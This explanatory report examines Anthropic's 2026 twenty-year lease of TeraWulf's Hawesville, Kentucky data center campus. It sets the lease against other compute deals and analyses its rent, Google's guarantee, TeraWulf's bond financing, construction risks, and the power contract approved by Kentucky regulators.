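# Anthropic's TeraWulf lease in Kentucky and its other computing deals of 2026

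## How does an AI company buy computing capacity?

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models. Training the models and running them for users takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips sit in data centers, industrial buildings that house computers and the heavy power and cooling equipment they need. AI companies rarely own all the chips and buildings they use. They get most of their computing capacity through contracts, which range from renting a few machines for an afternoon to leasing a whole campus for two decades.

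On 6 July 2026 Anthropic signed a contract at the long end of that range, a 20-year lease on a campus that the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf is building at Hawesville, Kentucky. TeraWulf (2026) expects about $19 billion in revenue from the lease. Anthropic also made computing deals that year with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller firms. The deals differ mainly in what the supplier provides and what Anthropic must supply itself.

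### Power, building, chips and operation

Computing capacity consists of power, a data center, chips and operation. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, listed the first three when describing his company's new capacity in late 2025, Computer Weekly reported. Power comes from a grid connection or on-site generators. The data center includes the cooling. The chips are accelerators, processors made for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and they come with servers and a network. Operation means the staff and software that keep the machines running and replace failed parts.

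Chips account for most of the cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power: $30 billion for computer hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia gave a higher figure, $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, in materials describing a package that also included software, operations and financing.

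The layers also have different lifespans. According to RBN Energy's report on Amazon's second-quarter 2026 results, the company spends the money for a data center about two years before it opens and can then earn from the building for more than 30 years. It buys servers only months before use, and they last six years at most. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, an owner needs 24 cents a year to recover each dollar spent on servers and networking and earn a return, compared with 13 cents for each dollar spent on the building. Total costs come to about $8.5 billion a year, but the owner of the chips bears the uncertainty over how long they stay useful. The yearly total would be about $13 billion if the hardware lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

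Three common kinds of contract divide the layers like this:

| Contract | Power and building | Chips | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Dedicated rental | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier maintains the hardware; customer runs its own work on it |
| Data center lease | Landlord; tenant usually pays the running costs | Tenant | Landlord looks after the premises; tenant runs the computers |

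### Cloud service

In cloud computing, the supplier provides every layer and the customer uses the machines over a network. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure are the largest suppliers.

Renting from a cloud provider is the fastest way to get a small amount of computing capacity. Through Capacity Blocks, AWS rents out clusters of up to 512 GPUs or 1,024 Trainium chips for at most six months, and customers can book up to eight weeks ahead. A block can start within minutes, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML*. These blocks are too small for a leading AI model. Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon launched in 2025 to build and run Claude, contains nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, hundreds of times as many as the largest block, and Amazon had to build it first. Customers who want capacity on that scale have to wait. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy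 said in July 2026 that demand for AI computing at AWS would exceed supply through 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.

When an AI company rents computing capacity from a cloud company, the cloud company raises the money to build it. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon expected $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and that its free cash flow had fallen to minus $7.6 billion, from $18.2 billion a year earlier.

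Who pays for idle machines depends on the customer's commitment. If a customer pays only for what it uses and then leaves, Amazon bears the loss. But Jassy told investors that customers usually contract AI capacity for at least five years, while servers break even in less than three. Amazon would therefore recover the cost of its servers well before the customer can leave. This assumes the customer can keep paying for the whole term.

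### Dedicated rental

A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. A prominent one is CoreWeave, of New Jersey, which began in 2017 by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to Lockwood, who writes on supercomputing, a CoreWeave customer rents a whole cluster for a fixed term, paying 15% to 25% of the contract's value in advance and the rest monthly. CoreWeave looks after the hardware and guarantees the customer exclusive access to a set share of the chips, perhaps 95%, each month. Lockwood gives four years as the average term, but it had risen to about five by the end of 2025, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*.

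Most of these contracts are take-or-pay: the customer pays for the capacity it reserves whether or not it uses it. The customer therefore bears the risk of idle capacity, an arrangement lenders prefer. CoreWeave raises the money for its chips mainly by borrowing against signed take-or-pay contracts. In 2025, it secured about $18 billion of debt and equity and lost $1.2 billion on revenue of $5.1 billion. Customers of companies like CoreWeave rely on suppliers with much less money behind them than Amazon.

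When chips have no committed customer, a third party can agree to buy their unused capacity. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reported that Nvidia must buy CoreWeave capacity that other customers leave unused, under an agreement valued at $6.3 billion that runs through 2032. Nvidia is also a CoreWeave shareholder, so it had more than one reason to agree.

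Dedicated rental is attractive because the customer can start work as soon as it moves its software in, if the cluster already exists. But much neocloud capacity has not been built yet. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had a little over 850 MW of power in active use and about 3.1 GW under contract. A customer who signs for a share of the unbuilt capacity must wait for construction, much as a tenant does.

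### Data center lease

A data center lease gives the tenant power, cooling and a network connection but no servers, according to the law firm Carpenter Wellington's *Key Considerations in Drafting and Negotiating Data Center Contracts*. The tenant brings the chips, which it may buy or rent from someone else. "Power, not space, drives economics," according to the rating agency KBRA. Such leases are usually measured by critical IT load, the electrical power available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and other building needs. The Hawesville campus is to have about 401 MW of critical IT load.

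The landlord raises the money for the building and the tenant raises it for the chips. By Epoch AI's breakdown, the tenant's share is roughly two thirds of the capital cost. The landlord relies on the lease to borrow its own share, and this has changed lease terms. Peter Bergan, a partner at the law firm Vinson & Elkins, told Facilities Dive that tenants could once leave by paying part of the remaining rent, but that such clauses are disappearing. Some landlords now refuse to let a tenant cancel even when the building is late, because lenders will not finance a project whose tenant might be gone in 18 months. The change is incomplete. In March 2026, KBRA still listed broad termination rights among the features that make a landlord's income harder to predict.

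The tenant therefore bears the risk of idle capacity for the whole lease, and Bergan calls a 15-year term standard. TechRadar reported that at the end of November 2025 the software and cloud company Oracle had $248 billion of commitments for leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. The landlord's risk comes after the lease ends, when it is left with a building designed for outdated equipment. Server racks keep getting larger and heavier, and some developers now build bigger shells than the first tenant needs.

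Tenants often wait a long time for capacity because few operating sites are vacant. Vacancy in the main American markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property firm CBRE cited by Facilities Dive, and customers had already committed to 80.4% of the capacity under construction. Most large tenants therefore lease a data center before it is built. *Data Centers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, warns that the grid connection alone can take months or years. TeraWulf plans to deliver the first capacity at Hawesville in the second half of 2027, a year or more after signing. Orrick advises tenants to insist on acceptance tests before they move in, rent credits for later failures, and a right to leave if the failures keep happening. The industry's usual target is 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year.

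Landlords announce these deals by their contracted revenue, the total they expect to receive over the initial term, before costs and without discounting for time. Hut 8, another cryptocurrency miner turned developer, signed a 15-year Texas lease in May 2026 with $9.8 billion of contracted revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The announcement also gave a figure of $25.1 billion, which includes three five-year extensions that the tenant may never take up. Even the smaller figure overstates the lease's value, because the payments arrive over 15 years. Spread evenly, they come to about $650 million a year, and at a discount rate of 8% they would be worth about $5.6 billion at the start of the lease. The revenue also depends on delivery, a condition CoreWeave attaches to its own $66.8 billion backlog, which counts as revenue only if the company provides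 the service.

A landlord signing a 15-year lease depends on the tenant being able to pay, and many AI tenants are young companies. To reduce that risk, a deal can include credit support, which is a guarantee, letter of credit or similar promise that the rent will be paid if the tenant defaults. When the neocloud Fluidstack leased space from TeraWulf in New York State in 2025, Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of its obligations. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) puts the contracted revenue at $6.7 billion over ten years, a little over twice the amount guaranteed. Nvidia has since agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a ten-year lease in Ohio taken by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

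Some deals fit more than one category. Some of Oracle's large cloud customers pay for the chips in advance, or buy the chips themselves and supply them for Oracle to run. Anthropic's newer approach, Anthropic Direct, combines chips it leases with dedicated buildings that other companies operate for it.

### What a gigawatt figure means

Companies now quote deals in gigawatts partly because different chips are hard to compare. A Trainium chip and an Nvidia GPU do different amounts of work, and new models of both keep coming out, whereas a megawatt is the same everywhere. Buyers are also short of power. CBRE ranks its availability, along with the time needed to deliver infrastructure, as the main influence on where tenants lease and what they pay. But gigawatts are a poor measure of computing capacity, because a tenant that refits a hall with more efficient chips gets more work from the same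 power supply.

A site's reported power also depends on where it is measured. Epoch AI distinguishes the power that goes to the GPUs, to the servers containing them, to all the IT equipment, and to the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses. Its cost model assumes that a facility draws 1.14 times the power of its IT equipment. At that ratio, Hawesville's 401 MW of IT power would mean about 457 MW for the campus. OpenAI's Ohio site is to have 8 GW for computers and 10 GW of new generation, and a news report could fairly use either number. Epoch AI's cost estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is equivalent to about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

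The larger problem is that the same word covers capacity at very different stages. Sometimes the figure is an upper limit. Hut 8's Texas site has approval for up to 1 GW, but the company may build less. OpenAI (2025) announced 10 GW of Nvidia systems under a letter of intent, which records a plan before the parties agree on a final contract. In other cases, the buyer has reserved capacity under a signed contract but has no machines yet. When Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity in April, it expected the first of it in 2027.

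Working capacity, the power a facility can already draw, is usually the smallest number and the hardest to find. Epoch AI lists it separately from planned size. It projects that the campus Amazon is building for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, will have a capacity of 1,925 MW in 2028, more than twice the average demand of the city of San Diego.

### Anthropic at the start of 2026

Anthropic owned almost no data centers at the start of 2026. Its first dedicated facility opened during the year, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), which draws on the prospectus of 26 October. Anthropic ran Claude on Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips that mostly belonged to other companies. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, and Google's TPUs were to supply a further gigawatt during 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic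 signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026). Both companies, like Microsoft, also sell their own AI products. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

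## What did Anthropic agree to at Hawesville?

Anthropic will lease the building at Hawesville directly from its owner, TeraWulf, rather than through a cloud company. TeraWulf bought the site, a closed aluminum smelter it now calls Justified Data, for $200 million in February 2026 and signed Anthropic less than six months later. On its August earnings call, TeraWulf (2026) told investors that other companies had competed for the space. It is now talking to those companies about Muskie, a second and larger site in eastern Kentucky.

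### The lease terms

TeraWulf plans to hand over the 401 MW in phases, starting in the second half of 2027 and finishing by early 2028. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026) noted that TeraWulf did not give the size of the first phase.

After the initial 20-year term, Anthropic can extend the lease twice, for five years each time. In its second-quarter results, TeraWulf (2026) put the contracted revenue at about $19 billion for the initial term and up to about $33 billion if Anthropic uses both extensions.

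The rent appears to go up over time, since these totals average $950 million a year for the initial term and $1.4 billion a year for the ten extension years. TeraWulf did not say in its July announcement or its August results whether the rent rises each year. A steady increase of about 2.7% a year would produce both totals, with the rent starting near $730 million and reaching about $1.2 billion in the twentieth year. Because the totals are rounded, that rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 3.5%. A level rent that jumps when Anthropic renews would fit the totals equally well.

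Anthropic will probably start paying for each hall as TeraWulf hands it over. That is how the leases work at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's campus in New York State. Nazar Khan, the company's chief technology officer, described the steps on the August call. Engineers first check that the power and cooling equipment is correctly installed, then switch on each system, and the tenant starts moving in its server racks. Once the hall passes performance tests, it counts as delivered and rent begins. If Hawesville follows the same sequence, Anthropic will need to have chips on site before it owes rent for the hall that houses them.

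Paul Prager, TeraWulf's chief executive, said the lease "creates a framework for future expansion" but gave no details. TeraWulf now has access to about 480 MW at the site, and the planned campus would need about 457 MW, which leaves little room for more computers. Expanding much further would require more power at Hawesville or a different site.

Anthropic's exit rights are also unclear. TeraWulf warned in its 2025 annual report that customers may be able to terminate their leases if delays exceed specified limits, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf’s AI Leasing Revenue Reaches 71% as Data Center Shift Accelerates* (2026). The warning covers TeraWulf's leases in general, and the company's July announcement doesn't give a delay limit for Hawesville or mention a right for Anthropic to leave once the buildings are finished.

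### Who guarantees the rent?

TeraWulf's lenders need Anthropic to keep paying until the late 2040s, but Anthropic does not yet have an investment-grade credit rating, which would mean that rating agencies consider it unlikely to default. In July, TeraWulf said only that it expected "an investment-grade credit" to support the lease. When an analyst asked in August who that would be, Fleury, the chief financial officer, repeated the phrase without giving a name.

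The supporter is Google. Its role was public by 6 November, when the Russian technology site ServerNews published *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026). That headline describes Google as a guarantor of TeraWulf's borrowing, but Faisal's *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (2026) describes a guarantee of Anthropic's rent. The difference matters to lenders because a rent guarantee is worth nothing to them if TeraWulf never finishes the buildings.

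According to Faisal, Google's guarantee takes effect once the last data hall is running. It ends when Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects in 2028. If the construction schedule and the rating forecast both hold, the guarantee will start in early 2028 and end later that year. It could last much longer, since the investment firm Blackstone has told investors that Anthropic may not get an investment-grade rating immediately after its November stock market listing.

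The guarantee therefore protects lenders if Anthropic remains a risky tenant after the campus is complete. It does not cover construction, or the months when the first halls are bringing in rent but the last are unfinished.

Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay Google for the guarantee. At Lake Mariner, Google instead guaranteed Fluidstack's rent in return for the right to buy about 14% of TeraWulf for almost nothing. Those rights became expensive for TeraWulf's other shareholders as the share price rose, and at the end of June 2026 TeraWulf carried them on its balance sheet at $1.8 billion. A fee costs TeraWulf cash, but the existing owners keep any further rise in the share price.

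### What the site will cost Anthropic each year

The average rent of $950 million a year comes to about $2.4 million per MW, or $197 per kilowatt a month. At the 8% discount rate used for the Hut 8 lease above, 20 equal annual payments would be worth about $9.3 billion when the lease starts. If the rent rises by 2.7% a year, more of it comes later, and the value falls to about $8.7 billion.

On top of the rent, Anthropic is to fund the server racks and other computing equipment at a cost of about $10 billion, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*. In the same document, TeraWulf estimates that the buildings and permanent site infrastructure will cost $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion. The computing equipment would be a little over 70% of the combined cost, close to the two thirds in Epoch AI's breakdown of a typical site.

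The $10 billion figure looks somewhat low. It works out to $25 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt would put the cost at about $12 billion. Nvidia's higher estimate would put it at $20 billion to $24 billion, but that estimate covers more than hardware.

Anthropic could spend less than is typical by using chips other than Nvidia's. Google's involvement at Hawesville would be consistent with a campus full of TPUs, but TeraWulf did not name the chips in its July announcement. The estimate may also be rough, since it comes from a document about the site's energy supply and Anthropic will not buy most of the equipment until 2027.

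Electricity is the smallest of the three main costs. A campus drawing 457 MW around the clock would use about 4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $40 million to the annual bill. At an assumed price of 6 cents, the bill would be about $240 million. The actual bill depends on the power contract and on how heavily Anthropic uses the machines.

| Cost | Basis | Average per year |
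|---|---|---|
| Computers | $10 billion spread over five years | $2.0 billion |
| Rent | $19 billion spread over 20 years | $0.95 billion |
| Electricity | 457 MW at all hours, at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.24 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic would spend about $3.2 billion a year at Hawesville, nearly two thirds of it on computers. Changing the assumptions would not affect these results much. The computers would have to last more than ten years before their yearly cost fell below the rent, and doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by less than a tenth. The table leaves out the cost of capital. At the 24 cents per dollar in Epoch AI's model, the yearly figure for computers would rise to $2.4 billion.

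TeraWulf did not say in July who pays for the electricity, but its profit target suggests that Anthropic pays for it on top of the rent. TeraWulf aims to keep about 85% of its leasing revenue as site-level profit. A $240 million power bill would equal about a quarter of the average rent, so TeraWulf could not reach 85% at Hawesville if it paid that bill itself.

Anthropic will also have to replace its computers several times during the 20-year lease. If each set lasts five years, it will need four sets, at a total cost of about $40 billion at today's estimate, twice the $19 billion in the headlines. Anthropic can decide on each new set when the time comes and could buy fewer chips if demand for Claude disappoints, but it would still owe the rent on the halls.

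### How TeraWulf pays for the campus

TeraWulf has to spend billions of dollars before Anthropic pays any rent. It started with its own money, and by the end of June 2026 it had put about $353 million into Hawesville, including the purchase price. Fleury said the company raised money early because in 2025 it had to rush to the markets after every deal. TeraWulf raised $1.2 billion from new shares in the first half of 2026, most of it in a large sale in April. It also took out and repaid a $100 million short-term loan in that half, but did not tie the loan to Hawesville in its results.

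Another part of the money comes from the sale of TeraWulf's 50.1% stake in a joint venture that is building a 168 MW campus at Abernathy, Texas. TeraWulf announced the sale on the same day as the Anthropic lease. A group led by Fluidstack, TeraWulf's partner in the venture, is buying the stake for about $530 million, compared with the roughly $450 million that TeraWulf had invested. TeraWulf received $250 million in July and expects another $150 million by the end of 2026 and about $130 million by the end of April 2027.

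Prager said TeraWulf sold because it wants to own its campuses outright and deal directly with the companies that use them. At Abernathy, it shared both the ownership and the customer. The sale was also well timed, since the proceeds equal about half the equity TeraWulf now plans to put into Hawesville.

Most of the money will be borrowed, and the planned amount has grown. Four days after the lease was announced, *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic* (Oladimeji, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that TeraWulf was seeking about $3.5 billion of debt. Morgan Stanley was to lead the financing, which would probably include high-yield bonds. These are rated below investment grade and pay more interest because they are more likely to default.

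By 4 December the plan was for about $5 billion of high-yield bonds and $1 billion of TeraWulf's own equity, according to Faisal, who draws on a Financial Times report. Morgan Stanley was still leading the sale and expected to launch it within days. The bonds had no rating or price yet. Faisal describes the earlier $3.5 billion as debt for the first phases only, so the two figures may not cover the same work.

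Even so, the budget has probably risen. The estimate of $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion for the buildings and site works out to $8.7 million to $10 million per MW. TeraWulf's updated guidance to investors is $10 million to $12 million per MW, according to The Block's *Bernstein reaffirms TeraWulf Outperform rating*. At that rate, Hawesville would cost $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion. The December plan would raise $6 billion, or about $15 million per MW.

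Some of that $6 billion will not go into construction. TeraWulf has to pay interest on the bonds before the rent arrives, and lenders usually want a cash reserve as well. At the end of June, the Lake Mariner project had about $400 million of cash set aside for these two purposes. TeraWulf's first project bond yielded about 7%, and at that rate interest on $5 billion of debt would be $350 million a year. Two years of interest and a reserve could explain most of the gap between $4.8 billion and $6 billion, but not the gap between $4.0 billion and $6 billion.

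Higher costs would normally reduce the landlord's return. Fleury told analysts that TeraWulf needs a return in the mid-teens, measured as a year's income from a site divided by the cost of building it. If TeraWulf keeps 85% of the average rent, its income from Hawesville will be about $810 million a year. That is a 17% return if the site costs $4.8 billion to build, but 13% to 14% if it costs $6 billion. If the rent starts at $730 million, the return would be lower in the early years.

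The bond sale will also make Hawesville more reliant on debt than Lake Mariner. Fleury said in August that TeraWulf's projects were "conservatively levered" and that Hawesville would follow the same approach. He expected debt to fund 68% of the Lake Mariner project after the company's latest contributions, down from 74% at the start. With $5 billion of bonds and $1 billion of equity, debt would fund 83% of Hawesville.

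The rent should still cover the payments comfortably if the campus opens on time. If TeraWulf repaid $5 billion over 20 years in equal instalments at 7% interest, it would owe about $470 million a year, a little under 60% of its expected average income from the site. With a starting rent of $730 million, the payments would take about three quarters of the first full year's income. A higher interest rate would narrow the margin, and Faisal reports that investors have become more selective about AI debt. TeraWulf's shares fell about 4% in overnight trading after news of the bond plan.

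### Construction so far

In November 2026 the engineering company Fluor signed a contract to build all three data center buildings, Faisal reports. TeraWulf had been working with Fluor on the project since at least August, when an analyst asked whether the construction contracts for Anthropic's campus were settled. Prager answered in general terms that TeraWulf likes to lock in prices, and that contractors had become more willing to accept fixed-price work now that the industry has a standard design for these halls.

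Labor is the hardest cost to lock in. Khan said that by the time TeraWulf signs a lease, it has usually settled most equipment prices or is about to. Hourly wages for electricians keep rising as more projects compete for them, and TeraWulf can only try to hold subcontractors to a range.

At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in New York, a shortage of electricians and changes to the design led TeraWulf and Fluidstack to agree on new delivery dates for two buildings. TeraWulf hired a second electrical contractor and needed about 1,000 electricians at the peak. The expected cost rose from $8.6 million to $9.1 million per MW. The estimate for Hawesville, a larger project than those two buildings combined, is 800 to 1,000 full-time construction jobs of all kinds. That estimate is too low if the work needs as many electricians as Lake Mariner did.

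Anthropic could itself cause delays by requesting design changes. Fluidstack made about 43 such requests for one Lake Mariner building, and Fleury said each one affected the cost and the schedule. TeraWulf agreed to contribute about $150 million towards design changes across the project and will recover more than $300 million in extra rent over ten years. A similar arrangement in Kentucky would raise Anthropic's rent above the announced $19 billion.

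The construction schedule is tight. Hawesville has a head start because it already has a working substation and high-voltage lines, and TeraWulf had spent about $150 million there beyond the purchase price by the end of June. But Khan said a construction cycle typically takes 12 to 15 months. A cycle starting with the Fluor contract in November 2026 would end between November 2027 and February 2028. TeraWulf could then meet its early 2028 target for the full campus. To deliver much capacity in 2027, however, it would need to finish the first halls faster than usual or have started them before Fluor signed.

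## Why build on the site of a closed aluminum smelter?

The Hawesville site already has the high-voltage power lines that a large data center needs. Smelters make aluminum by passing a strong electric current through dissolved ore. The smelter that Century Aluminum ran at Hawesville from 1969 to 2022 drew 482 MW continuously, slightly more than Anthropic's campus should need. When it closed, its lines and substation stayed in place.

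### From smelter to data center

The closure eliminated more than 600 jobs in Hancock County, on the Ohio River in western Kentucky. It also reduced revenue for Big Rivers Electric Corporation, the cooperative that owns the lines and charges for their use. In an August 2026 energy plan for state officials, TeraWulf (2026) put the lost revenue since 2022 at about $40 million. Big Rivers' customers still owe the cooperative for costs that date from when Century's smelters left its system.

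Century chose Oklahoma for its next smelter, the first new one in the United States since 1980, and put Hawesville up for sale. TeraWulf bought the site on 2 February 2026 for $200 million in cash. Century also received a 6.8% minority interest in the subsidiary developing the campus, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. TeraWulf put the full price at $301.9 million, including the estimated value of that interest and transaction costs.

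The price comes to about $750,000 per MW of critical IT load, less than a tenth of the $10 million to $12 million per MW that TeraWulf expects to spend on development. It includes more than 250 acres of buildable land, which is easy to find in western Kentucky, unlike a 482 MW connection.

### Time to power

The industry calls the wait for electricity at a new site "time to power". On undeveloped land, the developer first asks the local utility for a connection. The utility then studies whether its existing lines and substations can carry the extra load. If they can't, it has to find routes for new lines, get permits, and order transformers and switches with long delivery times. Someone also has to supply the electricity, which is difficult where power plants are already near capacity. Data Center Frontier reports that these steps can delay a large AI campus by several years.

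TeraWulf can skip most of the construction at Hawesville because five 161-kilovolt lines already reach the site and its substation is live. TeraWulf's Khan told Data Center Frontier that recreating this equipment today would take an "enormous" investment. TeraWulf's separate Muskie site lacks such equipment, so the utility there plans to build two transmission lines and a substation (Tate, 2026, *KY Power will build new infrastructure to support TeraWulf data center project*). TeraWulf had not named a customer for Muskie by October.

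Even with the smelter's old power connection, Big Rivers had to secure the transmission rights that Century held before TeraWulf could buy power under a long-term contract. The contract also needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator; the Rural Utilities Service, a federal agency that lends to rural utilities; and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market across much of the central United States. TeraWulf also had to clear away the smelter, a job still under way in August 2026.

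### How TeraWulf will buy electricity

TeraWulf signed its electricity contract on 20 March 2026 with Big Rivers and Kenergy, a cooperative that delivers power to homes and businesses in the area. Kentucky law gives Kenergy the exclusive right and the duty to serve customers there. Kenergy will therefore sell TeraWulf up to 482 MW supplied by Big Rivers. Big Rivers will buy this power on the MISO market and keep the output of its own plants for its existing customers.

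MISO sells two products that TeraWulf needs, capacity and energy. Capacity is a commitment by power plant owners to have their plants available when demand peaks, and an annual auction sets its price for each season. By 1 October each year, TeraWulf must estimate its peak demand for each season of the year that starts the following June. Big Rivers then buys enough capacity to cover those peaks, plus a reserve. Energy is the electricity itself. By 6 a.m. Eastern time each day, TeraWulf must forecast its hourly use for the next day so that Big Rivers can bid for it. If the campus uses more than forecast, TeraWulf pays for the extra at the market price, and if it uses less, TeraWulf is paid for the difference at that price.

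Big Rivers passes these costs on without a markup. TeraWulf also pays to use the lines and pays each cooperative an extra fee, called an adder.

| Charge | Amount | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | MISO market price | Hourly prices and TeraWulf's use |
| Capacity | MISO auction price | Each year's auction and TeraWulf's expected peak |
| Transmission | More than $10 million a year | Big Rivers' federally approved rates |
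| Big Rivers adder | More than $15 million a year | Rises after three years |
| Kenergy adder | More than $1 million a year | Rises after three years |

The public copy of the contract has the adder rates blacked out, but $15 million a year over 482 MW is about $2.60 per kilowatt per month. If the campus ran at full power all year, the two adders and the transmission charge would together add about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

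TeraWulf owes those three charges on the full 482 MW even if it uses much less. The charges begin the month after demand at the campus first exceeds 50 MW, or earlier if TeraWulf declares construction complete. TeraWulf cannot request a smaller connection until after the sixth year, and must then give at least 18 months' notice. A smaller connection also carries a higher Big Rivers adder per kilowatt. Big Rivers has already lost one very large customer at this site, and these terms limit its losses if TeraWulf's demand grows slowly or shrinks.

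The cooperatives also have strong protection against unpaid bills. TeraWulf must post collateral equal to twice its highest expected monthly bill, and must also prepay or secure a full year of capacity costs. If its unpaid bills exceed the collateral, Big Rivers can invoice it daily and Kenergy can cut off the power once a payment is a day late. TeraWulf expects a 3% school tax on its electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year, which implies annual purchases of about $233 million, close to the $240 million estimated earlier. At that rate, two average monthly bills would total about $39 million.

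### Price and interruption risks

TeraWulf's power bill will vary with market prices unless the company arranges longer-term deals. Big Rivers has no obligation to buy power in advance or hedge against price rises, according to Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Response to Commission Staff’s Second Request for Information* (2026). TeraWulf can ask Big Rivers to sign longer-term deals with particular power plants, but TeraWulf must bear all the costs and risks. If market prices doubled for a year, the bill would rise by about $230 million, roughly a quarter of the average rent. Anthropic would probably pay the increase, since TeraWulf couldn't meet its profit target if it paid the power bill itself.

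The power contract's initial term is also shorter than the lease: 15 years from the start of full service, compared with 20 years. If both start around the end of 2027, the initial power term will end in about 2042, five years before the lease does. The contract then renews automatically for five years at a time, so one renewal would cover the rest of the lease. But TeraWulf or either cooperative can stop a renewal by giving two years' notice.

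Anthropic is unlikely to lose its electricity in 2042, because Kenergy would still have a legal duty to serve the site. But a new contract could have higher adders or a different way of buying power, and Anthropic would have little leverage because it would have billions of dollars of computers in the buildings. The terms could change sooner, because the contract requires the parties to negotiate new pricing if Big Rivers leaves MISO or the market rules change.

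The other risk is that the cooperatives can reduce TeraWulf's supply to fix a local voltage problem, protect the grid or follow MISO's instructions. The most serious case is an Energy Emergency Alert Level 3, which means the grid is so short of power that the operator is cutting off customers or is about to. The cooperatives can then disconnect TeraWulf before homes and most businesses. Big Rivers told the state that TeraWulf would be "first in line" to cut back, but this is slightly overstated because the contract requires cuts first to customers on interruptible rates, who accept them in exchange for cheaper power.

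The computers would stop during a long power cut. As of June, TeraWulf planned only 10 MW of emergency generation, about 2% of the site's maximum demand, to run the network rooms and building systems. Some other AI campuses have their own gas plants, and TeraWulf could add generation at Hawesville if Big Rivers agreed. Without more generation, a three-hour power cut would cause as much downtime as the industry usually aims to have in 36 years, at five minutes a year.

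How much a power cut would hurt Anthropic depends on what the campus is doing. A training run can restart from its last saved state, so a short interruption would set it back a few hours. Serving users is harder to pause, and Anthropic would need spare computers elsewhere to take over. Anthropic could also earn some money by using less power when the grid is busy, because the contract lets TeraWulf join MISO programs that pay large customers to do so.

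### The Kentucky regulatory case

Anthropic signed the lease before Kentucky had approved the power supply. The state's Public Service Commission must decide whether an electricity contract's rates are fair, just and reasonable. Big Rivers filed the contract for this site on 14 April 2026, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Order* (2026) of 12 May, which opened an investigation (case 2026-00115) and suspended the contract for up to five months. TeraWulf asked for a faster decision, by 27 July, according to the commission's *Order* (2026) of 3 June.

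Many of the commission staff's early questions concerned reliability. In a list dated 27 May, the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) asked Big Rivers to provide its Level 3 emergency procedure and to say whether it could cut TeraWulf's supply without cutting that of other industrial customers. Staff also asked whether Big Rivers had studied how such a large load would affect the transmission system and existing customers.

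Attorney General Russell Coleman, who intervened in the case, asked for a list of all benefits and risks, and either a study of what serving TeraWulf would cost or a forecast of revenues and costs over the project's life. Big Rivers Electric Corporation answered in its *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026) that its marginal cost would be $0 because TeraWulf pays for everything. The cooperative had calculated seven versions of TeraWulf's bill from past and forecast prices, but filed them confidentially.

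The $0 answer is reasonable for Big Rivers' own accounts, as long as TeraWulf pays its bills, but it leaves out any effect on electricity prices in the wider market. Six days after receiving the answers, Kentucky Attorney General Coleman's office announced in its *Attorney General's Notice Regarding Supplemental Data Requests and Intervenor Testimony* (2026) that it would ask no more questions and present no witnesses.

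All four commissioners attended a public meeting at Hancock County High School on 27 July, but they took no evidence there. The next day Big Rivers filed a joint motion for a decision on the existing record, which meant no hearing and no cross-examination. The evidence therefore came almost entirely from the companies that had signed the contract.

Governor Andy Beshear added requirements for data centers in an executive order on 6 August. As TeraWulf describes the order, developers must show that they will protect residential customers from extra costs, pay their full share of taxes and discuss their plans in public. Commission staff asked for TeraWulf's response at a conference on 11 August, according to a cover letter from TeraWulf (2026), and the company filed its energy plan three days later. The company argued that the contract already met the governor's requirements and needed no changes.

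The Kentucky Public Service Commission approved the contract on 21 August, according to its official docket, *View Case Filings for* (2026). Big Rivers and Kenergy may carry out the contract as written, but they need the commission's approval to amend it. TeraWulf must file its noise and air-quality studies within 30 days of finishing them, so the commission approved the power supply before seeing either study.

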